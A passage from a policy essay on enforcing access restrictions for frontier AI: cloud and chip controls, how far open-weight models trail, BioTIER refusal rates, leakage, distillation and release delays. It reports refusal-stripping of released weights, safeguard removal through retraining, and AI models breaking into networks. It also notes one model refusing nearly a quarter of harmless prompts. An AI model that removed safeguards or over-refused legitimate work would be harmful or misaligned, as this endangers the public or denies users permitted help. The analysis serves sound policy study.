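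| Running the model in a sealed part of the chip that certifies what it ran | Evidence that customers get the model the auditor tested | About 2 to 3 years away |
| A hardware certificate for each answer | The same evidence, for a single answer | About 5 to 10 years away |
| A mathematical proof of which model produced an answer | The same evidence, without revealing the weights | About 5 to 10 years away |

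Outside supervisors still lack the technology they need most. Certified hardware would make it much harder for a provider to give customers a less restricted system than the one it gave testers. Nvidia's chips already support confidential computing, but none of the four large providers that Ansari examined offers it through its model API. Mathematical proofs work for small models but would add too much time and computation to be practical for the largest ones.

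A technology counts as "in commercial use" if a company sells it, even if it would not resist a determined opponent. Ansari judged none of the twenty technologies adequate against a skilled provider backed by a state.

Other proposals would put controls in the chips or around them. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends random chips a cryptographic challenge. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. Scher includes chips that run only approved models among the ways to verify a ban on AI research, but warns that some of these methods are not ready for use. Such chips could enforce an access restriction even on downloaded models, but someone would have to maintain a list of approved models, and the millions of chips already in use would lack this control.

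### What fits on one server

Compute controls lose most of their effect once someone has a model's weights, because a single server can run even a very large model. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model fills less than half of it and leaves room for the text it is processing. At 8 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1,000 gigabytes and barely fit.

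One such server reaches about 1% of the limit in the November rule. It draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. In 2025 the Commerce Department told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, a thousand times as much. Scher considers a cluster of fewer than eight H100s effectively undetectable, and a single server is barely larger. A group could also rent a server, which would cost about $17,000 a month at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and the bill would look like that of many small companies.

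Serving the public is different because it takes so much hardware. Suppose one server can answer 100 people at once, and a service has two million users online at busy times. The service needs 20,000 servers, which contain 160,000 chips and draw about 200 megawatts, not counting cooling. An operator can't hide a building that large from the power company or the chip maker.

A small group using one server can't run thousands of attacks in parallel, and each answer may take longer. But as Ansari notes, a model can often do better if it makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer, so attackers can make up for some of the missing compute by waiting. A gang that wants to break into one hospital, for example, may be willing to run the server for a week.

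### Which failures compute controls can address

Compute controls work better against defection than against the other ways a restriction can fail. If a provider rents its servers, the cloud company can stop hosting the restricted model within hours. The regulator would have to order this, since a cloud company has little reason to drop a paying customer. Withholding new chips is a useful threat against a provider with its own data centres only if the violation lasts long enough to matter.

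Controls on chips and cloud services do little about users who evade a provider's checks. For example, a criminal with a stolen login uses a provider that is legally allowed to have its chips. Cloud records may help investigators afterwards, for instance by showing that several suspicious accounts used the same rented server.

Chip controls can delay a company outside the restriction that hasn't yet trained an equivalent model, and they can limit how many customers it serves. Once the company publishes the weights, chip controls can still hinder a large business that resells access, but they can't stop a small group that has downloaded the model from using it.

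### Privacy and conflicts of interest

KYC checks for cloud customers create records on people who have done nothing wrong. The 2024 proposal covered payment details and the IP address used each time someone accessed an account. According to Allison and Triolo, French experts warned their president that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets. Egan and Heim argue, however, that a cloud company can identify large customers from its billing data without looking at their work.

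That reply is convincing for large training runs. It doesn't help with the single rented server, because finding a restricted model there would mean inspecting what every small customer runs, including clinics and law firms. Such surveillance would be hard to justify, since attackers could avoid it by buying a server instead. A sensible rule would require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent advanced chips and to report only very large users to the government. Anything more would require a court order.

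The cloud companies and chip makers best placed to enforce a restriction also have an interest in how it works. Google controls who can use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on its cloud, where it also sells its own Gemini models. It could be slow to approve Anthropic's customers, or learn from the records which customers are worth approaching. Senator Jim Banks said at a hearing in December that the chip maker Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

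Supporters of using cloud companies can answer that these companies already hold the records and can shut off access, so a government that replaced them would have to duplicate much of their work. The conflict of interest is manageable if the companies only carry out decisions made by others. A regulator would decide which provider to suspend, and an outside auditor would check that the cloud company applied the same rules to its own models. Staff who see a rival's customer records should not work in sales. An order from a regulator would also carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among three cloud companies to refuse the same customer.

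### Costs to allies and the incentive to build chips elsewhere

The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient has an American headquarters or parent. According to Holland & Knight, it also puts new conditions on sales to the United Arab Emirates, and some Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption. Governments in these countries may suspect that security is an excuse for protecting American cloud companies. US officials can reply that smugglers do use third countries. They can also point out that the controls are narrower than the worldwide permit system in a draft rule the Commerce Department withdrew in March (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

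But the exception for American companies is hard to defend as a security measure when a local company makes the same checks. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. For an access restriction, the United States could exempt data centres in any country that enforces the common standard. Allies would gain something by joining, and providers would have fewer places to avoid the restriction.

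The remaining objection is that each cut-off gives other countries another reason to build their own chips and cloud services. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on cloud access would push China to do this, and that the United States would no longer be able to see what Chinese customers were doing. Renting computing power to foreign customers may be safer than leaving them to use foreign data centres that outsiders cannot inspect, because the provider can monitor the rental and stop it.

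China has pursued its own chip supply even when American chips were available. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* reports that after Washington decided to allow H200 sales, the Chinese government asked companies to pause orders while it worked out how many domestic chips they should have to buy alongside them. Looser US rules would therefore probably not have ended the effort, though tighter ones may speed it up. New chip factories take years to build, so a cut-off can still support a restriction meant to last six months, but chips will provide less leverage for the next restriction, when more countries have an alternative. It therefore makes sense to use cloud suspensions for most breaches and to withhold chips only for serious or repeated ones.

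## Suppliers the restriction does not bind

A cloud company can suspend a provider that breaks the restriction, but no one can recall model weights that a foreign developer has already published. A criminal who fails a provider's checks may download one of these open models instead. How much protection the restriction still offers depends on how much less capable the open models are than the restricted ones, and on how many people would switch to them.

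### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it has just matched. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The gap on its general index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found a longer lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

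The choice of test explains part of the difference. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, placed its open model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, and rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* also describes closed models as more robust than open ones with similar scores.

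The most detailed comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

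Two stronger Chinese models followed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. On a benchmark of 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

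Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went further in August. In Anthropic's tests, it built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Mythos Preview had appeared in April, so the lag on that benchmark was less than five months. On a wider cyber index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

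All these figures describe past releases, and as *How far behind are open models?* points out, a past lag doesn't show how long the next one will last. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI's two newest models had broken into the institute's hardened network in every completed run. Zorz gives a median cost of $168 a run for the better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lag stays at four to seven months, counting from that announcement, anyone could download a comparable model between April and July 2027.

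For biology, comparisons with human experts are more useful than a lag in months. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, compares 13 open models on practical questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. They scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. But answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. A randomised trial with models from mid-2025 found no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' laboratory work, although the novices may have done better at some steps.

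### What open models refuse

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), of the biosecurity group SecureBio, discuss that trial among other studies in *BioTIER*, where they test which models refuse dangerous biology questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse to answer 398 of these for the general public: 249 about catastrophic harm and 149 about legitimate research that others could misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to what a model should refuse.

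The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer supplied what the user had asked for. In July the team repeated the test on four closed models.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused | Refused in the July repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
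| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% | Not repeated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not repeated |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% | Not repeated |

No open model refused even half of the dangerous prompts. Closed models varied widely. GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive within weeks, so a common standard would have to require that providers be tested repeatedly.

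A user rarely needs to try more than one model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strictest closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open ones are freely available. That conclusion is too strong for now, because the test counted wrong answers as help, and an old model's poor answer is a weak substitute for a good one from a frontier model.

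Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse more often. In November, Reflection ran SecureBio's prompts with different judges. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, and Reflection's own model, Beam, refused 64.6%. The older gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3%, compared with 47.1% in SecureBio's study, so the figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable. The bigger problem is that anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

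### How much misuse moves elsewhere

Leakage is the share of restricted use that moves to suppliers outside the restriction. In a purely illustrative example, 100 people want to misuse a model. Eighty start with a provider that follows the restriction, and 20 go straight to a supplier that doesn't. The providers block 90% of the 80, or 72 people. If 60% of those 72 then succeed elsewhere, about 43 of them still get the help they wanted, and the restriction stops only about 29 of the original 100.

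In general, if s is the share who start with bound providers, b the share of those whom the providers block, and w the share of blocked people who switch successfully, misuse falls by

s × b × (1 − w) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288.

| Blocked people who succeed elsewhere | Fall in misuse |
|---|---|
| 20% | 58% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 4% |

Stricter filters would make little difference. If providers blocked 99% of attempted misuse instead of 90%, total misuse would fall by 32% instead of 29%. Cutting the share of blocked users who switch to substitutes from 60% to 40% would reduce misuse far more, so a regulator may do better to focus on the substitutes.

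The switching rate will also rise once people can download an equivalent model. If it is 20% for six months and 90% for the next six, with the same number of attempts each month, misuse falls by 58% in the first half of the year and by 7% in the second. Almost nine-tenths of the benefit comes before the open model appears, so a restriction of this kind mainly provides temporary protection. The benefit is also slightly larger than these figures suggest, because people who switch early have to use a weaker model.

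### What defenders can do with the time

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in December to disconnect services that don't need the internet, deal with flaws within hours, monitor their networks continuously, take old systems offline if nobody can patch them, and keep tested backups. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. It is still good advice, because the AI-run attacks seen so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

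Software makers with access to restricted models can look for flaws in their software before attackers do. But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox patches that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Companies therefore have to deliver patches faster as well as find more flaws, or the extra patches could help attackers.

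A lag of four to seven months is long enough for a hospital that needs four months to install its patches, but far too short to develop and test a new vaccine. In biology, defenders can use the time to secure the physical steps of an attack, because an attacker with an unrestricted model still has to obtain the DNA. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, recommends mandatory screening of DNA orders and tighter control of dangerous pathogen data.

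### Distillation

A supplier not bound by the restriction can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training its own model on a restricted model's answers. Distillation also has ordinary uses. For example, Reflection trained one version of Beam for capability and another for safety, then used distillation to combine them.

Copying can undermine an access restriction because the new model gains the abilities without the controls. The original provider's identity checks and filters run only on its own computers, and whoever develops the new model can publish its weights. The most dangerous skills are harder to copy because the filters withhold those answers from ordinary accounts. But general programming skill carries over to hacking, and a developer that obtained a trusted-access account could collect some of the withheld answers. Providers should therefore be especially careful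 before verifying a company that trains rival models.

American companies complained about distillation throughout the summer of 2026. Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, according to the Center for AI Safety. In July, OpenAI found a smaller campaign targeting its own models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were among them.

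Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. A company that does so through disguised accounts is at least breaking a contract.

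The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses. But GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark only weeks later. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, Z.ai kept the base of GLM-5.2 and focused the later training on long practical tasks in settings that resemble an engineer's work. That training could account for much of the improvement, though distillation may also have helped.

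The public evidence therefore better fits the view that distillation is one factor among several. If distillation saved a developer two months, preventing it completely would lengthen a six-month lag to eight months. Defenders could use those two months, but the restricted capability would still spread.

### What people gain from open weights

Any limit on open models has drawbacks. Users would lose privacy and the freedom to adapt a model. They would also lose a dependable tool because, as AISI points out, the developer can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

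Open models are also much cheaper, which puts pressure on closed providers' prices. A long run on the simulated network cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The same run would have cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A hospital that can't let patient records leave its building can run an open model on its own machines. Biologists may also get fewer mistaken refusals from open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of SecureBio's harmless prompts, mostly on topics near the boundary, while most models refused less than 2%.

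Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into the company in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety group, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

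Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but a ban on open models with any hacking ability would also deprive companies like Hugging Face of models they could use to defend themselves. Most of the other benefits of open models don't depend on having the newest and strongest model, so a rule limited to the few most dangerous releases would preserve nearly all of them.

### Delaying or conditioning a release

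Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. The company published them on 28 August, after what it described as two weeks of safety tests and hardening, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

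The two-week delay gave defenders little time, particularly as few of them could use the model to prepare. The hardening didn't last. According to Kumari, Anthropic later made an altered copy with weaker refusals that could still do most normal tasks. A delay would help more if the developer first gave verified defenders API access for several months and only then published the weights.

A developer can also make release depend on a test. Before releasing Beam, Reflection assessed whether the model would add to the risk from models already available. The assessment included a 20-person trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3 as an aid to planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. As with other tests of added risk, a rule should require comparison with the models available on a set date. It should also be stricter for weights than for API access, because a developer can't correct a mistake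 once the weights are released.

A developer loses users and revenue during a delay, and a rival may publish first. A government could pay the developer for the months of restricted access. This would also give small open-weight companies a reason to submit their models for testing.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning dangerous material. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the Deep Ignorance experiment, in which researchers removed biological-weapons material before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models scored close to chance on questions about the subject but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models still did much worse than unfiltered ones after further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material.

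The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. No defence the researchers tried held up when someone both supplied such information and trained the model further. Righetti and colleagues call filtering increasingly brittle on its own, because coding agents make it easier for people with little expertise to retrain a model. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

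Developers don't always filter training data where filtering works best. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data before training Beam, but put off filters for specific kinds of harm until future models.

Other researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove after release, but any success would be temporary. Nobody will pay more to undo a safeguard than it costs to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling. If getting around a safeguard and training an equivalent model each cost $1 million today, and training becomes three times as efficient each year, the safeguard can impose a cost of at most about $37,000 in three years. Developers should still use such safeguards, because they discourage casual misuse and lengthen the lag a little.

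### Rules for companies that host open models

Many people who use a large open model lack the hardware to run it, so they send requests to a company that hosts it. These hosts are providers like any other, so a country can impose the same duties on every host within its borders, wherever the model came from.

A developer can attach conditions to open weights through a licence. IlSoftware.it reports that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some companies offering the model as a service to pass a safety review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set amount. The requirement doesn't cover smaller hosts, and a company that ignores it risks only a lawsuit from Z.ai.

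A public rule should apply to hosts of any size that offer a model above the capability threshold. In the leakage example, if such a rule cut the switching rate from 60% to 40%, misuse would fall by 43% instead of 29%. The rule would mainly affect people without the skill or money to run their own server. Hosts would pass the cost of vetting on to customers, and some customers would move to hosts abroad, so the rule should cover only requests for restricted capabilities.

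### Allies who want models of their own

American restrictions can also increase demand for open models. In June 2026, businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access to two Anthropic models overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this demonstrated a dependency that had been theoretical, because the producing country can now withdraw access to the best models within days.

Most of these countries can't build equivalents. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading models, and the cost of the most advanced ones multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a country that can barely afford such a model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money to afford the most advanced one in three years. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments concentrate on what they can achieve: running models on computers they control, pooling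 resources with neighbours, training specialists and keeping open models as a fallback.

The strongest open models have recently been Chinese, so a restriction meant to protect American security may push allies towards Chinese suppliers. It also gives those allies a reason to oppose any limit on open weights. The United States could reduce both problems with the negotiated access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski propose. A useful guarantee would let verified defenders in an allied country keep their access during a suspension, unless they were the reason for it. In exchange, the ally could apply the common standard to its own providers and hosts.

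### An international agreement

No group of allies can bind Chinese developers unless China joins the agreement. If a developer published open weights in breach of an agreement, everyone would see it at once, but other countries couldn't reverse the release. The agreement's requirements would therefore have to apply before release. Developers could notify a testing body of any model above an agreed threshold, let it test the model, and wait a fixed number of months before publishing.

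The British and American AI institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to be released. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, and they had no power to delay the release.

Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks could provide the first two steps of an agreement on weights. The waiting period would be much harder to negotiate, and general principles about human control wouldn't create one.

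China has some reason to agree to a compulsory delay in releasing model weights, because criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals as easily as against foreign ones. But Chinese companies also gain users around the world by releasing weights for free, and a delay would preserve the American lead. The United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as early warning of flaws that its restricted models find in software both countries use. A first agreement could cover only models that can carry out a complete attack unaided, and delay their release by three months to give both countries time to patch their hospitals and power grids.
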